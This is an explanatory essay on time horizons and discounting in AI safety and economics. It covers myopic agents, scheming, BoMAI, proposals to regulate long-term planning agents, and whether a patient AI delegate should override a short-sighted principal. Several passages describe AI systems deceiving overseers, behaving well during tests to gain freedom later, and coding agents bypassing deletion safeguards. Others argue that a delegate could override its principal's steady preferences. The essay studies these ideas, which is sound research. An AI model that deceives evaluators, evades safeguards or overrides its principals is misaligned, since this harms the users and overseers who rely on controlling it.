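# Short-sighted AI for safety, patient AI against short-termism

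## What a time horizon is, and how people and their delegates can differ

A time horizon is the stretch of the future that a decision takes into account. Economists use the idea to describe how people save, borrow and put things off. In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers use it to set how far ahead the system should plan. AI safety researchers disagree about how long a system's horizon should be. Some want systems that give weight only to the near future, because a system with nothing to gain later has less reason to deceive people or gather power now. Others want systems that look further ahead than the people they serve, because an obedient system will carry out short-sighted instructions as well as wise ones.

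Suppose a town council owns an ageing dam. Every year it agrees that the dam needs repair but leaves the work to the next budget. It can now hand the decision to an AI system. If it does, the council is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf someone decides, and the AI system is its delegate.

One available delegate is short-sighted and counts only costs and benefits that fall within the current budget year. It will leave the dam unrepaired, much as the council does, and give no weight to who controls the dam in ten years. The other delegate is patient and will probably order the repair, perhaps over the objections of the councillors then in office. But it also gives weight to anything that affects the dam in ten years, which may include whether the delegate itself is still in charge.

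### Gradual discounting and hard cut-offs

The usual measure of patience is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which value shrinks for each period of delay. Its symbol is γ for AI agents and, in this context, δ for people. An agent that expects rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on tries to maximize

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

When the discount factor γ is close to 0, little besides the first reward matters, and as it approaches 1, later rewards count almost as much as early ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a second reason for discounting, unrelated to impatience. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the discounted sum of an endless series of rewards stays finite and the standard planning methods reliably converge. So an AI system may have a discount factor for mathematical convenience, without anyone intending it as a judgement about how much the future matters.

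The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains that discounting by γ is equivalent to a fixed chance of 1−γ that everything ends at each step, with 1/(1−γ) as the expected time to the end. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as though each step had a 1% chance of being the last.

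The effective horizon is a rough scale, and rewards beyond it still count. With γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to include all but a chosen fraction of the weight. With γ = 0.99, including all but 1% takes 459 steps.

With a hard cut-off, the agent instead adds up its rewards at full value until some final step and gives no weight to anything afterwards. This form suits tasks with a known end, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that it also avoids the bias towards early rewards that discounting introduces. The two forms differ most when a very large reward is far away. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so a reward of 100,000 still counts for about 4, which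 may be enough to change what the agent does. With a cut-off at step 100, that reward would count for nothing, whatever its size. In the extreme case of a myopic agent, γ = 0, discounting gives weight only to the present step, just as a cut-off after that step would.

### Four quantities that share a name

People use "horizon" for at least four things, and arguments about short-sighted AI often go wrong by sliding from one to another.

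Foresight is how far ahead a system can predict the results of an action. The concern horizon is how far ahead outcomes still count in what the system is trying to achieve. A weather model has foresight but no concern horizon, because it forecasts next week's storm without trying to bring anything about. A person can also care about an outcome without foreseeing it. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes a driver who hits a pothole after misjudging it as small, despite caring about the impact.

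Their model shows how easily an observer could mistake poor foresight for impatience. A perfectly patient person estimates a future benefit, and the estimate is noisier the further off the benefit is. Knowing this, the person sensibly moves the estimate towards the average for benefits of that kind. If the average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the person behaves as if multiplying the benefit by 1/(1+αt), where α is the variance of the noise per period divided by the variance of the true benefits. With α = 0.1, a benefit ten periods away counts for half as much as an immediate one. This looks just like impatience, but it fades as the forecasts improve. If the council neglects its dam for this reason, a good engineering survey might be enough to change that.

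The optimization horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards the training process credits to an action. The trained system need not care about the same stretch of time. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long analysis of whether ordinary training could produce deceptive systems, imagines a model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. Training never penalizes the model for ignoring what happens later, but the model could still learn the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time, because that goal may perform just as well within the ten minutes. The analysis also describes a case where designers want the mismatch. A company immediately rewards a model for actions that look good for long-term profit, and the model comes to pursue long-term profit. These are thought experiments, but human evolution offers a loose precedent. Some people care about consequences a trillion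 years away, even though natural selection never acted on them.

Even the optimization horizon can be longer than it looks. *Scheming AIs* notes that although a language model trains by predicting one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, the usual architecture also pushes it to do computation that will help with later tokens.

Finally, the operating span is how long a system acts before a human must renew its authority. It need not match how far ahead the system looks. A thermostat can run for fifteen years while responding only to the current temperature, and an actuary who spends one afternoon checking a pension fund weighs payments due in sixty years. The council could likewise give a very patient delegate a one-year mandate, or a short-sighted one a permanent post. The length of the tasks AI systems can complete is growing fast. That affects how long an operating span is practical,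 but we can infer little about concern from it.

Researchers do not all use "time horizon" in the same way. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for the future moment at which someone assesses the outcome, and uses "temporal preference" for how value depends on delay. The paper also reports that language models discount delayed outcomes less steeply than people do.

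### The repair that is always planned for next year

The council's members think the repair is worthwhile, but they never want to do it this year. Economists call this present bias and model it with a second number, β, alongside the discount factor δ. *Time preference* sets out a version in which present costs and benefits count in full, and those t periods away are multiplied by βδᵗ. A β below 1 gives the present extra weight beyond steady discounting.

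Let β = 0.6 and δ = 1, so that present bias is the only source of discounting. The repair costs 10 now and saves 15 next year. Today the council values that saving at 0.6 × 15 = 9, which is less than 10, so it declines. If the council instead considers doing the same repair next year, both the cost and the saving lie in the future, so β applies to both. The cost now weighs 6 and the saving 9, so the council puts the repair in next year's plan. When next year comes, the cost is immediate again and weighs 10 against a saving of 9, so the council defers the repair.

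This is time inconsistency, which means making a plan and then, with no new information, preferring to abandon it when the time comes. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) gives the example of a man who decides each day to post a package tomorrow and still hasn't posted it by the end of the period. How such a person fares depends partly on whether they foresee their own bias. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) distinguishes naive planners, who believe they will stick to the plan, from sophisticated ones, who expect the bias to return. A naive council budgets for the repair every year and never makes it, while a sophisticated one would sign a contract today that binds it to repair next year, since that contract is worth 3 from today's standpoint.

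A β of 0.6 implies a rather strong present bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* pooled 86 studies and put β at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86). With the council's numbers, anyone with a β above two-thirds would go ahead with the repair. If the saving were 12 instead of 15, someone with a β of 0.75 would still not go ahead. Fixing δ at 1 is also a simplification. Akagi and Kurashima (2026) show in *Delta Matters* that both the behaviour and the best way to intervene depend heavily on δ.

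On the other hand, a council is a group, and groups seem to be worse at this than individuals. IGC (2024), an economic growth research centre, describes a field experiment with 425 community health workers in Pakistan in which randomly formed groups showed more present bias than individuals did. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They imagine two perfectly consistent people, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who choose whatever gives them the greatest total discounted value. Offered 10 each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If both options are pushed back by a day, the comparison is 13 against 13.35, so they prefer to wait. The pair is present-biased even though neither person is. When Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in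 the Lab*, asked volunteers to choose on behalf of groups with mixed patience, three quarters showed a present bias and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group can be consistent if it lets its members' weights change over time. Each member's weight has to shrink in line with that member's discount factor. In Jackson and Yariv's pair, the patient member therefore has about 110 times the other's weight after ten days. Over the years, a delegate that held a mixed council to its original plans would decide more and more as the most patient councillor would.

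AI systems can be inconsistent as well. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) cites the economist Robert Strotz's result that, when the weight on an outcome depends only on how far away it is, an agent is time consistent only if that weight shrinks by the same factor each period. A rolling cut-off does not meet this condition. An agent that counts each of the next five years in full gives no weight today to a flood in year six, but will give it full weight a year from now. A cut-off at a fixed date avoids this problem. In a simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent with a hyperbolic discount function (steep at first and flatter later) kept planning to take a small instant reward once more and then leave for a larger one, but it never left. This happened at only one of the settings tested, and agents with a constant discount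 factor were consistent throughout.

### A disagreement with no inconsistency

Now suppose the council has no present bias and discounts at a constant δ = 0.93 a year. Someone proposes a project that costs 10 today and pays 30 in 20 years. The council values the payoff at 30 × 0.93²⁰, or about 7.0, so it says no. Its delegate discounts at 0.95, values the payoff at about 10.8, and would say yes. The break-even discount factor is about 0.947, so a difference of 0.02, compounded over 20 years, is enough to make the council and its delegate disagree.

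The council rejects the 20-year project even when it considers it a year in advance. The cost then weighs 9.3 and the payoff about 6.5, the same proportion as before, so the council never plans the project and has no plan to go back on. A delegate that insisted on the project could cite only its own discount factor, whereas in the dam case it could cite the council's plan from the year before. Both refusals may be called short-termism, meaning the sacrifice of larger later benefits for smaller early ones, but refusing the dam repair is short-termist by the council's own standards, and refusing the 20-year project only by someone else's. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats loyalty as service to the principal's best interests, which could allow a delegate to override even a principal's steady impatience.

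### Instrumental incentives, power and scheming

An instrumental incentive is a reason to want something because it helps to achieve something else. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a test for one kind: an agent has an incentive to control a thing if controlling it directly would let the agent do better by its own objective. Many instrumental incentives are harmless. For example, a delegate that looks after the dam has a reason to want up-to-date inspection data.

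Power is a special case among useful things because it helps with almost any aim. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is the paper's stock example, while a person under physical restraint has little power. A large reserve fund and a mandate that no one could revoke would both give the dam delegate power, because they would be useful for maintaining the dam and for many other goals.

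Scheming is appearing to cooperate now in order to pursue other aims later. The delegate would be scheming if it followed every instruction during a trial year to win control of the sluice gates, which it meant to use in ways the council would reject. *Scheming AIs* lists three requirements: the system must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about what happens after the current training episode, and seek reward now as a route to power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

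*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming more widely, as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and doesn't require those goals to concern anything later. It reports 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, found by searching more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. In some of them, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. An agent can do that just to finish its current task. The narrower kind of scheming requires a concern horizon that extends past the current task.

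## The case for AI that does not plan far ahead

If scheming requires a concern horizon that extends past the current task, one way to prevent it is to build systems whose concern horizon ends with the task. Deceiving an overseer (the human or system that judges what an AI does), resisting shutdown and gathering power usually have immediate drawbacks and later benefits. A system that gives the later benefits no weight has no reason to accept the drawbacks.

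In its trial year, the dam delegate has to spend months following instructions it would rather ignore before it can win control of the sluice gates. A delegate that cares only about today's maintenance report gains nothing it values from those months of obedience. It also loses nothing if the council switches it off tonight, once the report is in, and it has no use for a reserve fund it can't spend until next year.

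Steep discounting may not be enough to prevent deception. Suppose a deception reduces an agent's reward by 1 now and increases it by 1,000 after 50 steps. Any agent with a discount factor above about 0.87 would still gain from it. An agent at that level has an effective horizon of less than eight steps, which most people would call short-sighted. Advocates therefore tend to ask for a discount factor of 0, or for a hard cut-off at the end of an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task.

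The argument applies only to later payoffs. A short horizon gives a coding agent no reason to respect a safeguard that blocks its current task.

### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online post about difficulties with the idea, illustrates the argument with a small game. In each episode, the agent can press a button or not. Pressing gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that multiplies next episode's reward by γ values pressing at 1 − 10γ, so it presses only if γ is below 0.1.

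The post compares this to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get more. The aim here is to build an agent that reliably presses the button, even though we would normally admire one that waits. Leaving the button alone stands for deception, because both involve giving up reward now for reward later. An agent with a discount factor of 0 (the post calls this a discount *rate* of zero) counts only the immediate +1, so it presses the button.

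Even such an agent might not press the button. Suppose the agents in successive episodes all reason alike and know it. If they all press, each gets 1 and inherits −10 from its predecessor, for a total of −9. If none of them presses, each gets 0. An agent that cares only about its own episode, but treats its choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose, will prefer 0 to −9 and leave the button alone. This reasoning is called superrationality. An agent that considers only what its choice can cause would treat the predecessor's choice as settled, and press. The post suggests deliberately building agents of this second kind. It warns that they do worse on many decision problems and so might rewrite themselves to reason differently, although an agent with no interest in later episodes would presumably gain little from doing so.

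Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If the −10 instead falls on every agent after step 1,000, an agent that assigns more than a 10% chance to already being past step 1,000 won't press the button, to protect itself. A real system might be similarly unsure whether it is still in training or already in use.

A myopic agent could also have "do not press the button" as its goal. The post describes the comparable case in real training as unlikely, but the possibility means that a short horizon removes one motive for deception without guaranteeing honest behaviour.

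### An aim that ends with the answer

Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, proposes using myopia to rule out deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training to protect aims that its developers would reject. He wants a system whose objective concerns only the action it outputs, not that action's effects on the world, so his definition of myopia doesn't depend on a number of hours or days.

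His main example is a model that tries to output whatever HCH would output. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies, and so on. To work out what HCH would advise about a dam, the model may have to reason in detail about the next fifty years, but it does so only to match HCH's answer, and its goal doesn't depend on whether the dam stands.

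Hubinger accepts that a model that imitates something deceptive will deceive, so the safety has to come from whatever the model imitates. He claims that a myopic imitator adds no new reason to deceive. Running the trustworthy original instead is impractical because the originals that would be both safe and capable enough are far too slow and expensive. He also doubts that imitating HCH would be powerful enough, and would move to stronger objectives that still concern only the output, such as finding the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior beliefs with the evidence.

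Designers must still ensure that the model does not strike the kind of bargain that superrational agents strike over the button, rewrite itself into something with longer-term aims, or create other agents that plan ahead on its behalf. Hubinger thinks these problems are not very hard. As a proof of concept, he points to LCDT, a decision theory in which an agent chooses as though its actions could not influence other agents. He admits that LCDT is less natural than he would like, because the designers have to specify what counts as an agent.

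### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter describe BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who sets its tasks and enters its rewards. BoMAI tries to maximize its reward only within the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room.

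While the door is shut, nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world. It could try to persuade the operator to do something for it outside, such as setting up a bank account or tampering with the machinery that delivers its rewards. But the operator would have to open the door, which ends the episode, and BoMAI doesn't count rewards that come after that. An agent that understands this has no reason to seek power outside the room. The paper contrasts BoMAI with AIXI, Hutter's earlier mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, which would eventually seek arbitrary power to interfere with how it gets its reward.

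However, BoMAI has to learn how the door works. It begins with a very large set of hypotheses about where its rewards come from. Some may fit all its observations so far but wrongly imply that events outside the room will affect its reward. If BoMAI came to rely on one of these hypotheses, it could be dangerous.

To deal with this, the designers make BoMAI's initial beliefs penalize hypotheses that need a lot of memory. In their proof, they assume that one of the hypotheses is true, and that an accurate model of the room needs less memory than an equally accurate one that also tracks how the outside world could affect the rewards. They also make assumptions about a human who helps BoMAI explore. Under these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious approaches 1 as the memory penalty grows. BoMAI also becomes at least as good as its human helper at earning reward,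 which is what the paper means by "human-level".

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post presenting the work, Cohen says he suspects that BoMAI is unambitious for its whole lifetime, but that he has shown only that it eventually becomes so. We would most want a guarantee in the early period, before BoMAI has discarded the wrong hypotheses. A later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still has only informal arguments about this period. No one could run BoMAI as specified, either. The paper compares it to minimax, which plays a game perfectly by examining every line of play and is useful mainly as something to approximate.

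A council could use a practical version of BoMAI to get a fifty-year maintenance plan for a dam. An engineer would sit in the room, question the agent, score the plan and leave with it. The agent's reward would depend on that score, not on how the dam later fared, so the engineer's ability to judge the plan would limit how good it could be.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

Five years after the first BoMAI paper, Cohen wrote *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024) with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. The article proposes that governments forbid the development of "dangerously capable" long-term planning agents, which are the opposite of BoMAI. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, describes long-term planning agents as ones that can plan over long periods far more effectively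 than humans. The worry is that such an agent could often achieve its goal better by deceiving the people in charge or removing them from the decision. An agent would count as dangerously capable if its developers had used enough resources in training that it might have dangerous abilities, so regulators would not have to wait for it to display them.

Developers can't safely rely on testing to decide whether to forbid a system. A test in the real world could cause the irreversible harm it was meant to rule out, and in an artificial setting a capable agent may recognize that it is being tested. If it plans far ahead, it then has a good reason to behave harmlessly, because it gives up little during the test and gains freedom to act later. It would leave the button alone for the same reason. A safe agent and a dangerous, patient one would therefore both pass, and we would learn very little from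 a pass about which one we have. Osogami also describes a simpler case, in which an agent behaves well until a fixed date, by which time its developers will have released it.

This objection has less force against myopic agents and weak ones. An agent that truly cares about nothing after the test has no reason to pass it for the sake of what comes later, and a weak agent can't tell a test from real use. But the objection does rule out using tests to clear the agents that the article would forbid.

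Osogami agrees that nobody should develop such agents, but he objects to using the amount of computation in training as the criterion, which is the only specific one he finds in the *Science* article. Agents increasingly get their ability to plan from computation at the time of use, for example by searching through many possible plans. That computation is also hard to regulate, because many copies of an agent can work in parallel and reuse each other's results. He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of T.

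This would regulate how long an agent operates without changing how far ahead it cares about. Anyone can count actions, whereas nobody can yet read off what an agent cares about. But the approach has a milder form of the problem with testing, because a patient agent could behave well through any number of short runs while it waited for a longer one. Adding one action at a time limits how much the agent could gain from any single extension, but it doesn't make the agent's record more informative.

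The law has not gone nearly as far as either proposal. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US executive order of October 2023 made long-term planning a reason to forbid a system. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it places duties on the provider, such as supplying technical documentation. The executive order, which President Trump later repealed, also relied on training computation.

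### Can short tasks add up to long-range work?

If short-sighted systems are much less useful than far-sighted ones, people will probably build the far-sighted ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention the extreme case of an agent that does no planning at all, which might be safe but obviously useless. Much of what people want from advanced AI, such as designing infrastructure or running a research programme, takes years to produce results.

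One reply is that people can do the long-range reasoning themselves and give the AI short pieces of work. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for building systems from steps that humans can understand, and for having humans supervise those steps rather than the final result. It gives long-range forecasting and policy decisions as examples of where this should help most, because there are no outcomes to learn from when, for example, a forecast can't be checked for thirty years.

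Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *Scheming AIs*, thinks that much AI safety research would divide up this way. An AI could draft papers in response to comments, run brief experiments, look for bugs in a codebase or try to break through a security measure, and none of this seems to require long-term goals. The people who decide what to do with the work could remain responsible for avoiding bad results in the distant future, such as poisoned drinking water a century from now.

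A short-sighted AI could also help with long-range tasks that people can't do themselves. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes a plan and then, as events unfold, each next step. It cares only about the reward for each proposal, and it isn't powerful enough to take control of the reward. If the person can recognize a good next step, even one they couldn't have come up with, then the AI's best way to earn its immediate reward is to propose steps that really do lead towards the billion dollars. If the person is a poor judge, they will get plans that look good but don't work, which is bad but much less frightening than plans designed to help the AI take over.

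Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, doubts that any arrangement of this sort avoids the danger. In reply to Hubinger, he gives the example of an AI designing a system of molecular machines that has coherent effects in the physical world over hours and days. He argues that this work is itself far-sighted, so it doesn't matter whether each component of the AI is short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that its transistors have no model of the future. Yudkowsky endorsed another participant's summary of this as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans succeed in bringing about specific far-off consequences, the AI must have reasoned about far-off consequences.

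Hubinger agrees with the law, so the dispute is about whether a system can reason about the distant future without coming to care about it. A participant called dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, said that deception comes from the same reasoning that makes a planner effective, and that no simple filter will remove the deception and keep the reasoning. On this view, a myopic imitation of a powerful planner will either be less powerful or still be dangerous. Hubinger asked in reply how a myopic agent would come to deceive anyone if the process it imitates doesn't.

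Carlsmith makes a similar argument to Hubinger's. He accepts that the billion-dollar plan contains superhuman, far-sighted optimization, but argues that the AI produces only the kind its supervisor rewards, and that its own final aim is the reward for the next step. This seems logically right, since an AI can foresee distant outcomes without caring about them. It shows that such a system is possible, but not that training would produce one.

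Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, is more worried about usefulness. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he argues that an AI that cares only about how its next proposal would look to an auditor might be unable to do anything significant. Suppose that such an AI is designing an aircraft and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project closely can't tell. Because the AI doesn't care whether the aircraft ever flies, the auditor must not only confirm that the email is reasonable but also pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals as the one that moves the project forward. Byrnes suspects that the auditor would have to redo much of the project to manage that.

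An auditor may also misjudge an AI's requests for information. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI working on cheaper lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) says it is unsure about a safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't see whether the AI is really unsure, so the training favours requests that look informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones that would resolve the AI's confusion. Byrnes also mentions a move by the program AlphaGo that surprised expert Go players. An auditor who approves only what humans can understand would have rejected it.

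Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Byrnes is about how much easier it is to check a step than to find it. The billion-dollar example assumes that checking is easy. Byrnes expects checking to take almost as much effort as the work itself on a long project, where the reasons for each step depend on everything that came before. Both could be right about different tasks. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof regardless of how anyone found it, but fully checking a fifty-year maintenance plan takes fifty years. Byrnes also limits his argument to future systems that learn roughly as a human brain does, and says it might not apply to language models.

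In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes joins Yudkowsky in criticizing the hope that we could build highly capable AI that never acts on preferences about the distant future. But he understands Yudkowsky to expect powerful systems to have *only* such preferences, and he disagrees. He thinks an AI could also want humans to remain in control throughout, just as people care about how they reach a goal as well as about reaching it. When Byrnes repeated this account of Yudkowsky's view in *Foom & Doom 2* in 2025, a commenter replied that Yudkowsky had never said it.

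Carlsmith lists several reasons why someone might accept his example and still be pessimistic. The tasks that matter most for safety may be too hard even to check. Developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to keep them short-term. A powerful short-sighted agent might also be fairly easy to turn into a dangerous long-sighted one, which also worries him. He still argues in a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, that we don't need AI systems whose long-term aims we would be happy to see pursued to the limit, especially at the intermediate levels of ability that would be most useful for safety research.

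### The pull towards longer tasks

Carlsmith's remaining worry is competition. If far-sighted systems do the work better or more cheaply, some developers will train them whether or not anyone needs them. He expects strong pressure to do so, because people want things like the highest possible profit over the coming year. Even safety training adds to this pressure. A company that trains a model to refuse to help build a bomb wants it to refuse even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years. The company therefore wants the model's concern about harm to extend far beyond a training conversation that may last only a minute.

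The tasks that AI systems can complete are getting longer very quickly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human would need to do it, and looks at tasks the AI completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, describes the growth as roughly exponential across recent generations of models. It treats this as a measured trend rather than a law, because researchers dispute whether the tasks are comparable from one generation to the next and whether the results carry over to messier work outside the tests.

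METR's "time horizon" measures the length of tasks, not a system's aims. The length is given in the hours a human would need for the same work, whatever time the AI takes. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions it requires, so it is a property of the task and not of the system attempting it. They also report that the same model can complete noticeably longer tasks when engineers improve the software around it, such as the parts that store notes or recover from errors, and these improvements don't change the model's aims.

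Training on longer tasks may still affect what systems come to care about. If developers reward an agent only when it finishes a month's work, training has to credit that reward to actions taken weeks earlier, which lengthens the optimization horizon. Chen and colleagues find that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by adding feedback on individual steps. Such feedback doesn't necessarily make training short-sighted, because an early action can still receive credit for feedback on later steps.

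Longer tasks also make the cut-off less effective. An agent that cares about nothing beyond its current task is very short-sighted if the task takes a minute, but much less so if it takes a month. During a month-long project, it could hide a mistake in the first week to avoid closer supervision in the third, or collect passwords and computing resources early to use later. It would benefit from these actions before the cut-off, so it would have a reason to make the effort.

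## The case for a delegate more patient than its principal

Under Carlsmith's division of labour, AI systems do the short tasks and people look after the distant future. The case for a patient delegate starts from the premise that people often do this badly, as when the council left its dam unrepaired.

An obedient AI system won't change that, and a capable one may make it worse. A council that wants to put off a repair has to find a legal way to do it, draft a justification and answer its engineers. Sometimes this is so much trouble that the council does the repair instead. A capable assistant can handle all of it in an afternoon. It can also find reserves to spend early, and ways to borrow against later income, that the council would have missed. As these systems improve, the council's current wishes will more often override what it wanted last year and what it will want next year.

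A patient delegate could carry out the plans that its principal keeps abandoning, much as independent central banks set interest rates without interference from politicians facing an election. The argument is most persuasive in cases like the dam, where the delegate only has to stick to the council's plan more firmly than the council does and needs no view of its own about how much the future matters.

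### Three corrections that people run together

A delegate could correct short-termism by undoing the council's present bias, which holds the council to a plan it made, or by supplying better forecasts, which give it new information. It could also apply a higher discount factor than the council's own. Only this last correction overrides a preference that the council holds consistently and would keep if it knew all the facts.

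A helper can sometimes correct for a person's present bias and still leave the decisions to them. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) models a present-biased person who works through a network of tasks towards a reward, and who gives up if the perceived cost exceeds β times the reward. A helper makes limited changes to the network so that the person finishes and completes certain essential tasks on the way.

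With the council's earlier numbers (β = 0.6, a cost of 10 and a saving of 15), the council declines the repair because the cost of 10 exceeds the discounted saving of 0.6 × 15 = 9. Suppose a helper splits the repair into two stages that cost 5 each. The discounted cost is now 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8, which is less than 9, so the council starts. It also finishes, because the second stage costs 5 and the saving is still worth 9. However, a naive council would rather start next year, because it values that plan at 3 today and starting now at only 1. The helper also has to remove the option of waiting, perhaps with a grant that lapses in December.

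All this assumes that there is a patient plan to restore. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) models people who know that their future patience is uncertain, and finds no obvious "long-run self" whose preferences could serve as the standard. A council whose membership changes at each election might be similar. Last year's plan would then be the plan of a more patient council, and a delegate that enforced it would simply be favoring last year's council over this year's.

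### How much could better forecasts do?

Noisy forecasts can make even a perfectly patient council look impatient, because they shrink its valuation of a payoff t years away by Gabaix and Laibson's factor of 1/(1+αt). With α = 0.11, the council would value the 20-year project's payoff of 30 at 30/3.2, or about 9.4, and refuse to pay 10 for it. The council that discounts at 0.93 would also refuse. A perfect forecast would raise the patient council's valuation to 30, and it would approve the project, but the other council's valuation would not change.

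These councils call for very different responses, but no one can tell them apart from their refusals alone. Gabaix and Laibson argue that discounting caused by poor foresight is not evidence of what people really want, so a delegate that corrects it serves its principal's own preferences.

The forecasts might have to improve a lot. If noise makes a distant benefit count for half its value, halving the variance of the forecast errors raises that to two-thirds, and reaching 90% requires cutting the variance to a ninth. Averaging nine independent forecasts would achieve that. An AI system can produce nine forecasts in seconds, but if they all rest on the same data and the same mistaken assumptions, their average will be little more accurate than a single forecast.

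Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence from both monkeys and people. Monkeys seemed to discount rewards at 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but the same monkeys showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging. People chose more patiently when they had to wait an hour before dividing work between now and later. Among older workers, a lesson on how delaying retirement increases US Social Security payments reduced early retirement by four percentage points a year later. That is a worthwhile effect from a cheap intervention, but the lesson left most people's decisions unchanged.

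We can't infer from these results what share of short-termism comes from bad forecasts, and Gabaix and Laibson say that ordinary discounting and present bias also exist. One partial test is whether people want to bind themselves. A council whose only problem is forecasting will never want to, because it expects to know more next year and wants to be free to use what it learns. If a council asks for a binding contract, it therefore probably has a problem with self-control. If it doesn't ask, it may be bad at forecasting, or it may be present-biased without realizing it. In most experiments, people show only weak demand for commitment and will pay little or nothing for it, which fits either explanation.

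Better forecasts can also weaken the case for a long-term project. If projects of some kind are worth 1 on average, a project that will be worth only 0.5 looks better the further away it is, because more distant forecasts are noisier and so fall closer to the average. With a better forecast, the council would sometimes cancel such a project.

It still seems sensible for a delegate to try forecasts first, because they don't override anyone. But if the council understands a good forecast and still refuses, and it has no earlier plan that it abandoned and could return to, only a different discount factor will change the decision.

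### Should planners be more patient than citizens?

The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy defended this kind of override in *The social discount rate* (2004). They assume that people discount the past as well as the future. At 40 you care more about what you can spend now than about what you will be able to spend at 60. By 60, what you spent at 40 matters less to you and you may wish you had saved more, but you could only make that decision at 40. Caplin and Leahy conclude that private choices lead to the most short-sighted of all the efficient outcomes, and that policymakers should be more patient than citizens.

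Suppose the council discounts the past by the same factor of 0.93 a year that it applies to the future. Today, the 20-year project appears to lose about 3. In 20 years, the council will see a benefit of 30 and a cost discounted to 2.3, a gain of almost 28. A planner who considered only these two views would approve the project even if the later one received just 10% of the weight.

In a later review, *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2023) explain who gains and who loses from this. When preferences are consistent, the present self loses and the future selves gain, so the planner is favoring the future selves. With hyperbolic discounting, which produces present bias, the present and future selves can all gain. People then save too little even by their present standards, because they expect their future selves to spend whatever they save,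 and a project that locks the money away can help. This is a good reason to keep the dam repair separate from the 20-year project, even though a patient delegate would approve both.

Caplin and Leahy also limit the argument when the beneficiaries are other people. Suppose savings earn 4% a year, and a government that wants to help the next generation puts 100 into a project that earns 2%. After 20 years the project is worth about 149. The government could instead plan to tax the old 149 in 20 years and give the money to the young, who would be just as well off. Today's taxpayers would need to save only about 68 now to cover the tax. A patient delegate that approved every low-return project for posterity would therefore waste a lot of money. But the alternative works only if the government can make such transfers and later governments honour the plan. It also can't help a single person, because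 the only way to move money between someone's present and future selves is to save or invest it.

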